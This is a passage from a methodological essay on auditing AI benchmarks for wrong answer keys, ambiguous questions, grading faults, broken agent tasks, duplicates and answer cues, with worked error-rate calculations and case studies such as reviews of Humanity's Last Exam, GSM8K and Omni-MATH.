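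Those counts from the BenchBench audit are compatible with error rates as different as 0.7% and about 6%. If all four flags raised by only one reviewer were false alarms, the reviewers found one flawed item in 146, or 0.7%. If all the flags were right and each reviewer raised three, each caught only one of the three flaws that the other found. That suggests a sensitivity of about a third and roughly nine flawed items, or 6%, including some that neither reviewer noticed (author's own calculation). The published rate of 3.4% counts every item that either reviewer flagged.

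The reviewers also rated each item from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Alpha for these ratings ranged from 0.02 for the correctness of the key down to −0.88 for ambiguity. Alpha can be negative even when reviewers hardly differ. If one reviewer gives every item a 5 and the other gives every item a 4, alpha is close to −1. Zheng and colleagues suspect that their reviewers used the scales differently, and they relied on the yes-or-no verdict instead. A practice round on shared examples might have revealed the problem before the audit.

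High agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they are right. Both teams that relabeled TACRED reported good agreement among their own annotators, and each applied its own rule consistently, but their rules conflicted. Alt and colleagues decided that a "native of Potomac" was born in Potomac and lived there, while Stoica and colleagues ruled that "native" indicates only birth.

### Combining several verdicts

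When reviewers disagree, the auditor needs a rule for combining their verdicts, and the choice of rule can change the measured error rate severalfold. The table shows the author's own calculations for a benchmark in which 3% of items are flawed, assuming that reviewers make independent mistakes and have the same sensitivity and specificity as before.

| An item counts as flawed if | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms in 200 items | Observed rate |
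|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer flags it | 70% | 97% | 5.8 | 5.0% |
| Either of two reviewers flags it | 91% | 94.1% | 11.5 | 8.5% |
| Both of two reviewers flag it | 49% | 99.9% | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| Any of three reviewers flags it | 97.3% | 91.3% | 16.9 | 11.4% |
| At least two of three flag it | 78.4% | 99.7% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

Counting any single flag as an error makes sense when the goal is a clean benchmark and losing some good items is acceptable, as in the three-developer review that produced SWE-bench Verified. But it is a poor way to estimate an error rate. The audit of Korean speech benchmarks, for example, rejected 8.8% of its items under the rule in the second row. Reviewers as accurate as those in the table would reject that share if the true error rate were about 3.4% (author's own calculation). The Korean reviewers may have been more accurate, but nobody measured their accuracy.

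The majority rule comes closest to the true rate here, and it requires only two people to review every item, with a third deciding where they disagree. In the example, the first two would disagree on about 14 of the 200 items, so the audit would take about 414 verdicts instead of 600 (author's own calculation).

Real reviewers' mistakes are not independent. People who learned from the same textbooks tend to miss the same flaws, so extra reviewers usually help less than the table suggests.

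### Three reviews of Humanity's Last Exam

Reviews of Humanity's Last Exam show how much these choices can change a published figure. The exam has 2,500 difficult academic questions, and its builders accepted only questions that leading models failed. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and that the models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers.

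Such a filter concentrates wrong answer keys, just as removing easy items from a draft does. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 11% of the 13,000 (author's own calculation). Human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields then had to find these errors. Each question received one to three reviews in a first round, and organizers and expert reviewers approved the final selection in a second. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

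In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

The exam's builders, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), replied in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They report a new expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, with a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

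The most extensive review is by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Review | Questions | Reviewers | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 on chemistry and biology, text only | An AI agent that searches the literature, and independent experts | Published research directly contradicts the answer | About 30% |
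| Phan and colleagues | A subset on biology, chemistry and health | Subject experts | Experts disagree with the answer, and one dissenter is not enough | About 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Outside experts, then in-house experts who also saw models' answers | A fault in the question, answer or reference solution, or doubt that reviewers could not resolve | 668 verified, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

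The builders make a good point about single dissenters. Changing that rule alone moves their own figure by seven points, more than half of the gap between 18% and 30%. However, 18% is not necessarily closer to the truth. Requiring more than one dissenter removes false alarms, but because these questions are highly specialised, it also discards flaws that only one reviewer knows enough to see.

Phan and colleagues also argue that such disagreement is normal for expert-level benchmarks, since doctors often disagree about complex health questions. That is a weak defence of this exam, because its rules require each question to have an unambiguous answer that experts in the field accept. A question that experts still disagree on breaks that rule even if its listed answer is correct.

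FutureHouse's standard is also imperfect, because an answer key that conflicts with published research is not always wrong. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Someone defending the key could reply that oganesson belongs to the noble gas group and is certainly rare. Reviewers could accept all these facts and still disagree about whether to count the item as flawed.

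The Alibaba team's reviewers verified only 668 questions without changes, but the other 73% of the exam is not all faulty. The 1,143 revised questions include some in which only the reference solution needed correction, and graders ignore that solution. The team's test results allow a better estimate. After the revisions, GPT-5.2 scored 38.0 points higher on the text-only questions whose wording or key had changed, and 9.95 points higher on the whole text-only exam. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 26% of the text-only exam, and the results of four other models give the same share (author's own calculation). Some of these changes only repaired notation, so the share of wrong keys is probably lower. Counting the uncertain questions as well would raise the 26% to a little over half.

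Higher scores after the revision are weak evidence that the new answer keys are right. The in-house experts saw models' answers while deciding which questions to accept, and the repairs also drew on model-generated proposals. If the models shared a mistake, it could have passed into the new keys and raised their scores.

### Setting the reviewers' task

A reviewer who sees the answer key first may find reasons to accept it. Solving the item without the key avoids this, but then the reviewer's own mistakes look like flaws in the benchmark. As a compromise, Alt and colleagues had annotators choose from a list that contained the original label, the models' predictions and other plausible labels, without showing where each came from. For questions with a worked solution, reviewers can first answer on their own, then read the key and solution, and record a verdict at both stages. The second stage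 lets them find their own errors, and comparing the two verdicts shows how often the official solution changed their minds.

Reviewers who read a plausible solution quickly, without taking the time to solve the problem themselves, will miss errors in it. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to it. The question asks how often the second model accepts a draft if both models are the same. The original answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on a graphics chip can give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues corrected it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are identical. A reviewer in a hurry could easily mistake the explanation about chips for expert knowledge.

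In 100 hours, reviewers can spend five minutes on each of 1,200 items or half an hour on each of 200. Suppose the quick review has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%, and the slow one 90% and 99%. If 3% of the items are flawed, the quick review flags about 6% of them all, with an interval from 4.8% to 7.6%. The slow review flags about seven items, or 3.5%, with an interval from 1.4% to 7.1% (author's own calculation). The slow review's interval is wider, but only that interval contains the true rate.

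Whoever settles disputes between reviewers should judge the item independently before hearing their arguments, since discussion may favour the more confident reviewer. Auditors should keep the original verdicts so they can calculate agreement and see how much the result depends on the rule for combining verdicts.

Reviewers also need to be able to answer "uncertain". Otherwise they have to guess when in doubt. Wrong guesses become false alarms or missed flaws, and nobody can later tell which verdicts were guesses. But an "uncertain" label can also reflect the reviewers' lack of expertise. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and labeled questions from fields with less clear-cut answers "uncertain". Many humanities questions may therefore have this label because of who reviewed them. For each uncertain question, the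 team recorded the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it, to guide later reviewers.

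## Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and grading faults in a small sample

How many flaws a reviewer notices depends partly on what the auditor provides. A reviewer who sees only questions and their answer keys may catch most wrong keys but cannot catch any grading faults, no matter how many items are in the sample.

### Wrong answer keys

To find a wrong key, a reviewer needs to solve the problem independently or consult a source that settles the answer. One GSM8K question asks how much money four girls raised in total. Alexandra raised $430 and Kim $320 more than that, while Sarah raised $300 and Maryam $400 more than Sarah. Truong and colleagues point out that the key, 2,280, is wrong because 750 + 430 + 700 + 300 is 2,180. The official solution uses 400 for Sarah instead of 300. A reviewer who only skims the solution may miss the error because the first two steps are right.

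Sometimes a reviewer can reject a key without solving the problem. Ansari and colleagues describe a question in Humanity's Last Exam that asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. The key, −√2, must be wrong, because a cosine is never greater than 1 and so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The correct answer is 2 − √2. The exam's human reviewers had missed the error.

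Reviewers need a source to check factual answer keys. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of how models cope with misleading context, had two annotators check each of 150 items, and both accepted 149. However, the annotators worked without outside materials and assumed the source facts were correct. The audit is good evidence that the texts fit the intended design, but the annotators could not have found a false fact this way, however many items they checked.

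Reviewers who see the key first may accept a wrong one. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a similar bias in people who label objects in images while seeing a proposed label. Asking them to choose without a proposal avoids the bias but takes about twice as long. Such a bias varies in strength between people. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised earlier error markings on machine translations, including false ones that the researchers had planted. On average, the raters removed most of the false markings, but a minority often left them in place. An audit with only two or three reviewers could easily include one such person.

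In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), 18 primary care physicians reviewed questions from MedQA, a set written in the style of US medical licensing exams. They first answered without the key, choosing more than one option if they wished, then saw the key and could change their answers. At least three physicians reviewed each question. The average overlap between their answers rose from about 50% before they saw the key to about 75% afterwards.

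Part of this increase probably came from physicians recognising their own mistakes, since the questions cover many specialties and the physicians spent only about four minutes on each. Others may have deferred to the key. The overlap figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the physicians had seen the key from the start, the auditors would have had only a figure like the 75%, and might have mistaken it for independent agreement.

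*HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models make decisions that fit a described character. In its audit, three experts who had not built the benchmark each answered 176 items without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 items, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert upheld all 19 keys. Since the audit found no wrong keys in 176 items, the rate of wrong keys is probably below 1.7% (author's own calculation). In *FrontierScience* (2026), reviewers read the question, answer and explanation together. This makes errors in the explanation easier to find, but a reviewer's approval is weaker evidence than a matching answer reached independently.

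When a reviewer's answer differs from a hidden key, auditors still have to find out why. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions without seeing the keys. When both disagreed with a key, the researchers could not tell whether the question was too hard, the key was wrong, or British and American medical practice differed. The clinicians also saw a model's answer to each question, and one of them agreed with the model less often after the researchers told them both that it did poorly on such questions. Auditors who want independent answers should therefore hide model responses as well as the key.

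Wrong keys are often unrelated mistakes, so finding one may not help reviewers find the next. A well-made test may have very few. *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* examined six years of exams and found that only 0.6% of items needed correction, mostly because they had several correct answers or a wrong key. At that rate, the chance that a random sample contains no such item is 55% for 100 items and 30% for 200 (author's own calculation).

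### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguity is hard to notice because a reader often settles on one meaning without realising there is another. Ansari and colleagues give an example from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. A problem about a magnetic material asks for an energy but does not say which of two common conventions it uses for spin, a quantum property of particles. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A physicist who uses the same convention as the problem's writer will get the answer in the key and not notice the omission.

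The item's writer is even less likely to notice. Tu, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) that people who build a solution come to see its unstated choices as obvious. A second reader who has not seen the solution is more likely to question them.

Some ambiguities are visible only to people with the right background. In a question from ThaiExam, a doctor is running to an emergency when the national anthem starts, and everyone in Thailand is expected to stand still for it. The options include running on and taking a route where nobody can see, which is the key. Truong and colleagues call the question ambiguous because they consider running on the better moral choice, while the key reflects the exam's emphasis on outward conformity. Their reviewer was a native Thai speaker, and a reviewer from elsewhere might have called the key wrong instead of calling the question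 ambiguous.

Auditors can look for ambiguity by collecting several independent answers, but they must then decide how much disagreement makes an item ambiguous. In the *HEART-Bench* audit, one of three experts chose a different answer on 19 of the 176 items. The ambiguity rate is 11% if every split counts and 0% if the fourth expert's rulings are accepted. Counting every split is probably too strict for items that ask for the most likely choice, since a sensible person can misjudge which of two plausible choices is more likely.

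The MedQA review counted a physician as finding a question ambiguous if they still chose more than one option after seeing the key. Among the questions not removed for missing information or wrong keys, physicians chose an average of 1.065 options before seeing the key and 1.119 afterwards. Some apparently added the official answer to their own instead of switching to it. Under this definition, revealing the key makes questions look more ambiguous. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* concludes that ambiguity is harder to judge than missing information or a wrong key, because most of the questions ask for the "best" or "most likely" option.

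Specialists also disagree about whether a question is sound. Ansari and colleagues had two physicists examine each of 196 model answers that graders had rejected. The physicists gave the same explanation for the rejection in 71% of cases. In 53 of the 56 disagreements, one blamed the question or key and the other blamed the model or the grader.

It can be equally hard to tell an ambiguous question from a wrong key. In a GSM8K question, a $20,000 car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The keyed answer, $7,400, comes from subtracting 21% of the original value, or $4,200, each year. Taking 21% off the remaining value each year gives about $9,861 (author's own calculation). Truong and colleagues count this as a wrong key, but another auditor could reasonably call the question ambiguous. The combined rate of the two flaws is therefore often more reliable than either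 rate alone.

### Grading faults

To see a grading fault, reviewers need model responses and the grader's verdict on each. On GSM8K, the grader that Truong and colleagues studied took the last number in a response as the answer, even if that number was only repeated from the question. It also rejected "3 PM" when the key was 15:00.

A grader's faults tend to recur because the same grader marks every item, so a small sample can be enough to find them. Ansari and colleagues drew random samples of 100 problems from two physics benchmarks and reviewed the answers that the graders rejected. Both samples used one answer per problem from GPT-5.6-Sol. The intervals in the table are the author's own calculation.

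| | PRISM-Physics | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rejected | 74 | 22 |
| Fault in the question or key | 26 | 18 |
| Grading fault | 48 | 3 |
| Model's mistake | 0 | 1 |
| 95% interval for grading faults | 38% to 58% | 0.6% to 8.5% |

In PRISM-Physics, a grader that compared answers by fixed rules rejected one solution that differed from the key almost only in writing bx/m instead of (b/m)x. One hundred problems are more than enough to show that this grader is unfit for use. UGPhysics, which adds a language model to its rules, had far fewer grading faults, but the sample leaves their rate uncertain by a factor of more than ten. Both intervals cover only faults that made the grader reject this model's answer, because the reviewers did not check accepted answers. Another model might also have written its answers in a form that caused grading faults on other problems.

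Fixing a strict grader can make it too lenient. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined a 41-item benchmark whose grader rejected correct answers whose wording was not on its list. Adding the missing wordings changed 46 verdicts on ten items, all from wrong to right. The paper notes that a longer list can only change verdicts in that direction, and that each new entry could also let a wrong answer pass. After such a fix, reviewers should therefore also read some of the newly accepted answers.

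### The first 100 questions of GSM8K

Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions for all three kinds of flaw, as graded in HELM, a public leaderboard that runs many models on the same benchmarks. They gave OpenAI's o1 model each question with its answer key and several model responses. The model classified each question as valid or invalid and, if invalid, named one kind of flaw and gave a reason. People then reviewed its judgements.

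About 30 of the 100 questions were invalid. Truong and colleagues report that 93.3% of the invalid questions had grading faults, 3.3% were ambiguous and 3.3% had wrong keys, which corresponds to 28, one and one of the 30. The table gives exact intervals, calculated as if the 100 questions were a random sample (author's own calculation).

| Flaw | Questions found | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
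| Grading fault | 28 | 19% to 38% |
| Ambiguous question | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Wrong key | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |

This is strong evidence that the grader has a common fault, and the exact rate hardly matters for the decision to fix it. The inspection provides much weaker evidence about the answer keys. HELM uses 997 GSM8K questions, and the interval for the number of wrong keys among them runs from the one already found to about 54 (author's own calculation). The inspection therefore doesn't show that the keys are 99% correct.

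The first 100 questions are also not a random sample. This probably matters little for the grading faults, because the same program marks every question. It could matter more for wrong keys if, for example, a more careful person wrote the questions at the start of the file.

The inspection seems to have understated the other flaws. In an earlier revision of GSM8K, other researchers labelled 88 of the 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain about nine such questions, and the chance of finding two or fewer is below 1% (author's own calculation). The two teams may have used different criteria, or the first 100 questions may contain unusually few flaws. The one-category rule may also have contributed, since a question with both unclear wording and a grading fault could appear under only one category.

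### A close reading of 4,428 mathematics problems

Omni-MATH is a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised version, Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read all the problems twice, checking whether each one asked a question, contained the necessary information, and had an answer that a grader could compare with a key. The mathematician did not check whether the keys were right during these readings.

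The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), many only to repair formatting. It also tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary grading. Some of these were proof problems whose answer key contained only a phrase such as "Proven". Others were estimation problems, which the original contest scored by how close the answer was, while the benchmark's grader required the exact number.

The next table gives, for each tag, the chance that a random sample contains at least one problem with that tag (author's own calculation). Some problems have more than one tag.

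| Tag | Problems | Share | Chance in 100 items | Chance in 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a proof | 115 | 2.6% | 93% | over 99% |
| Refers to an image | 61 | 1.4% | 75% | 94% |
| Asks for an estimate | 54 | 1.2% | 71% | 91% |
| Empty, duplicate or otherwise unusable | 25 | 0.6% | 43% | 68% |

If the builders had checked a sample of 200, they would probably have noticed the first three faults and could then have searched the whole file for words such as "prove", "figure" and "estimate". Model responses would also have helped, because GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer 28 of the 61 problems with images. The benchmark's own grader, a language model called Omni-Judge, marked 27 of these replies wrong.

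Ballon and colleagues then compared Omni-Judge with a newer model, GPT-5 mini, on the 4,181 problems without tags. The two graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. Excluding cases where the problem or key was faulty, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it incorrectly assessed whether two expressions were equal.

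That figure describes only the disagreements. If it holds for all 338, Omni-Judge misjudged about 280 of GPT-5's answers, or 7% of the total, plus any that both graders got wrong. A random sample of 100 answers would contain about seven of these errors (author's own calculation), so a small audit could have found the problem if its reviewers could judge olympiad mathematics.

GPT-5 scored 83.5% when graded by Omni-Judge and 84.5% when graded by GPT-5 mini. The scores were close because most of the disagreements between the graders cancelled out. Omni-Judge was stricter on about 190 answers and more lenient on about 150 (author's own calculation). For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was 6.5 points, enough to move it from third place to first among the five models tested. An auditor who compared only GPT-5's total scores would have concluded that the choice of grader hardly mattered.

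The 100 disagreements also exposed 14 faulty items that two readings had missed. Eleven had wrong or incomplete keys, which the readings had not been meant to check. The other three were ill-posed, which the mathematicians noticed only when they tried to solve them. One incomplete key belongs to a problem that asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also works, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of solutions, but GPT-5 mini marked the answer wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key.

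### Agent tasks

Many agent benchmarks have around 100 tasks, so auditors can look at all of them. But reading a task is often not enough to check it, so auditors tend to lack time for each one.

People reviewed the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 with help from language models before release, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28 still needed repair. In 16 of these, the instructions and tests did not match. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query. Its tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions did not mention this, which a careful reader could have noticed.

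Twelve of the tasks had faults that reviewers could not have found by reading, because something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed after release. Every one of these changes broke the reference solution, the builders' own answer to the task, so running that solution was the reliable way to find the faults. Running it also reveals missing software and tight resource limits, and in some tasks the reference solution itself reached the limit on memory or disk space.

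Reviewers who check each part of a task separately can miss faults that are visible on the page, because each part may look reasonable on its own. Tu and colleagues found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. The benchmark's builders later confirmed all 12. The instructions for one task specified the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read a different file. Another task required a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the tests checked for the drugs' ordinary names.

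When an agent fails a strict test, the test may be faulty or the agent may have left the work unfinished. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) advises reviewers to check whether the prompt told the agent to build the missing piece or only the tests require it. If most competent developers would write a solution that the tests reject, the task is at fault.

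If a reference solution passes, the task is possible, but the tests may still accept bad work. To check for this, reviewers can submit a deliberately incomplete solution, which the low-coverage tests in SWE-Bench Pro would often accept. They should also grade the same work more than once. When Buchanan and colleagues tried their method on 34 tasks from another collection, manual review found a grader whose verdict could change between runs. It also found two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 of the 34 tasks.

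Even the environment's own messages can mislead reviewers. In MedAgentBench, agents work with simulated health records. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the benchmark never carries out an agent's request to add something to a record, yet it returns a success message. The builders had documented this simplification, but the grader counts the message as evidence that the agent did the task, so a reviewer who reads only the transcript will see nothing wrong.

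*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, or 4.7%, to broken tasks, including some that depended on search engines that no longer worked. Builders who can't run every task can replay a stratified sample before release, as the paper recommends. Tasks that use live websites also need repeat checks, since they may work on release day but fail a month later.

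### The smallest rates that 100 and 200 items reveal

If reviewers noticed every flaw, a random sample of 100 items would have a 95% chance of revealing a flaw that affects 3.0% of the benchmark, and a sample of 200 would have the same chance of revealing one that affects 1.5%. If they notice only half of the flawed items they see, the flaw must affect 6.0% of the benchmark for a sample of 100 to have that chance, or 3.0% for a sample of 200.

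The table applies this to different kinds of evidence. The shares of problems noticed are assumptions, because few audits measure them. For wrong keys, they are the sensitivities of the quick and slow reviews in the previous section's example. For ambiguous questions, each reader is assumed to have a 50% chance of noticing the problem. For grading faults, one response in four is assumed to trigger the fault. Readers and responses are also assumed to be independent, which is optimistic. The rates are the author's own calculation.

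| Flaw | What the reviewer has | Share noticed | Smallest rate, 100 items | Smallest rate, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Question and key, read quickly | 40% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong key | Own solution or a source, then the key | 90% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Ambiguous question | One person's reading | 50% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Ambiguous question | Three independent readings | 88% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
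| Grading fault | Question and key only | 0% | Never revealed | Never revealed |
| Grading fault | One model response with its verdict | 25% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Grading fault | Eight responses with their verdicts | 90% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Missing software or impossible agent task | A run of the reference solution | 100% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Test that passes incomplete work | A run of one deliberately incomplete solution | 50% | 5.9% | 3.0% |

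## Defects of the whole benchmark that item review misses

Reviewers can judge every sampled item correctly and still miss defects in the benchmark as a whole. Some of these defects, such as duplicates, involve how the items relate to one another. Others involve how the items relate to a model's training data or to the ability the builders want to measure. Reading more items helps little with most of these defects, but quick checks of the whole set can detect many of them.

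### Duplicates

Suppose 500 questions in a benchmark of 10,000 items appear twice. A random sample of 200 items would contain about 20 that have a copy in the benchmark, but would have only about an 18% chance of containing at least one complete pair. Reviewers would have to read about 775 items to raise that chance to 95% (author's own calculation). The same reviewer would also have to read both copies and remember the first on reaching the second.

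A program can compare all 50 million pairs. To find exact copies, it only needs to convert each item to a standard form and look for identical results. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which draws on Taiwanese exam papers, combined each question with its sorted options, so that a question with reshuffled options still matched, and found 31,312 groups of duplicates.

The duplicates also let the builders check the answer keys, since copies of a question should have the same answer. The program flagged 27 groups with conflicting keys, and a manual check found that only two of the conflicts were real. Most of the others involved missing figures or differences in spacing and punctuation. The comparison has to use the text of the answers, not their letters. In another dataset, comparing letters produced 322 apparent conflicts, of which only one was real. Matching keys can still be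 wrong, because an exam board can repeat its own mistake.

Finding slightly edited copies requires a looser comparison. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. In many of the exam years it drew on, more than 30% of the questions also appeared in another year. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) planted five known copies in each of its comparisons, a sensible precaution because a search that finds nothing may be broken. It also reports near-identical items in overlapping subjects of MMLU.

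*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that builders had removed duplicates from only 32.9% of the code benchmarks it surveyed, although doing so takes little effort. The harm depends on which items are duplicated. Suppose 500 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions are copies of others. If the copied questions are typical of the benchmark, scores hardly change, although they rest on only 9,500 distinct questions. If most of the copies concern one topic, that topic counts for more than the builders intended.

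### Answer cues

Some benchmarks have patterns across many items that reveal the correct answers. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the correct option was originally the longest in over 55% of questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. The word "always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct ones. In a sample of 200, the longest option would be correct about 110 times instead of 50 (author's own calculation), but reviewers would have to count to be sure of the pattern. The builders lengthened 136 wrong options, which reduced the share from over 55% to 43.2%, still well above chance.

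Detecting weaker patterns requires the full set. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) examined 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes to test candidates for appeal court judgeships. The correct answer is A in 28.9% of them. Only about one in four samples of 200 questions would show a statistically significant excess of A's, whereas the excess in the full set is nearly ten standard deviations (author's own calculation). Shuffling the options removes this cue and is particularly useful for machine-written questions, since *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested placed too few correct answers at D.

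Counting can detect only the cues that someone has thought to look for. A more general test gives a model the options without the question. Ovcharov did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, using eight random option orders per item. The model chose correctly 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, compared with 0.2 items expected from guessing. No simple rule about length or position scored above 30.1%.

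One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the law's wording. A model that knows the legal phrase can pick the right option without seeing the question, but a reviewer would see nothing wrong with the item.

Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku could usually guess. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the questions, which is below chance, but OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. Of 18 models not used in the filtering, four scored well above chance and the other 14 were within about three points of it. This undermines the argument in *FormationEval* that answer cues help all models equally and so don't distort comparisons between them. The argument may hold for an obvious cue such as length, but not for one that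 takes legal knowledge to recognise.

The test needs a control for models that favour one position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected by chance, only because it answered A on 92% of the items and A was the correct answer to more than a quarter of them. Auditors could mistake this for a small leak. If they move the correct option to each position in turn and average the results, a model that always answers A scores exactly 25%.

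Researchers disagree about what it means when a model scores well without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick correct answers from the options alone. On questions it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU (chance is 25%) and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options (chance is 10%). These figures measure how much the options give away, but not how much of that an ordinary model uses when it can also read the question.

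Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that scores from the answer options alone overstate how common shortcuts are. If the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model may pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. They count only the first as a shortcut. They had three models answer from the options and guess the missing question, then excluded items where the guess was right. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this cut the share of items counted as having shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

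The 6% may be too low. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, so a model that reconstructs the question may be remembering it. Auditors can settle some of these cases by reading the items that models guess, so the test is a good way to choose items for a targeted audit. If they only want to know whether the options give away the answer, 200 items are enough to detect a leak as large as Haiku's, which would produce about 77 correct answers instead of the 50 expected by chance (author's own calculation).

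The same idea works for other inputs. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) withheld the video from six video benchmarks and found that accuracy stayed well above chance.

### Shared templates

Because items from one template tend to share faults, ten of them tell an auditor less than ten unrelated items do. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

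design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of items reviewed per template, and ρ is the correlation between flaws in items from the same template. ρ is 0 if a flaw in one item doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the template's other items, and 1 if every template is either entirely sound or entirely flawed. Dividing the number of reviewed items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would provide the same information.

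If auditors draw 20 templates at random from a large collection and review ten items from each, a correlation of 0.5 within templates gives a design effect of 1 + 9 · 0.5, or 5.5. The 200 items then provide as much information as about 36 independent ones. At an error rate of 5%, the margin of error grows from 3.0 percentage points to 7.1. The table gives the equivalent number of independent items for other cases (author's own calculation).

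| Templates drawn | Items from each | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 182 | 133 | 100 |
| 50 | 4 | 154 | 80 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 105 | 36 | 20 |

The loss of precision comes from drawing templates instead of items. If auditors draw 200 items at random from the whole file, the ordinary confidence interval for that file's error rate is valid, because every set of 200 items is equally likely. The design effect matters if they use the result to predict the error rate of templates not yet written.

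Shared templates can also help an auditor. If 100 templates each produce 100 items, and one template has a fault that affects all its items, a reviewer who recognises the fault in one item can correct the template and repair all 100 at once. The chance of seeing the fault depends on how the auditors choose their 200 items (author's own calculation).

| Items reviewed | Chance of seeing the faulty template |
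|---|---|
| Ten from each of 20 random templates | 20% |
| 200 random items | 87% |
| Two from every template | 100% |

Checking ten items from each of 20 templates is the worst choice whether or not the auditors find the fault. The true error rate is 1%, but four times out of five the auditors miss the fault and report 0%. Otherwise, they find ten flawed items and report 5%.

Auditors can't cover every template when there are thousands. If they review one item from each of 200 templates out of 2,000, they miss a single faulty template 90% of the time. Even an item from the faulty template may look sound if the fault appears only with certain values, such as a sentence that is wrong only when the number of books is 1. Benchmark builders can have a program generate and test every combination of values, or at least the extreme ones.

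All this requires knowing which items share a template. Builders who generate items can record each item's template, but outsiders may have to infer it, and text matching will miss templates whose wording varies. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines duplicates more broadly and tells its question generator to avoid any question that follows the same solution steps as an earlier one, even if the wording, numbers and setting differ.

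### Contamination

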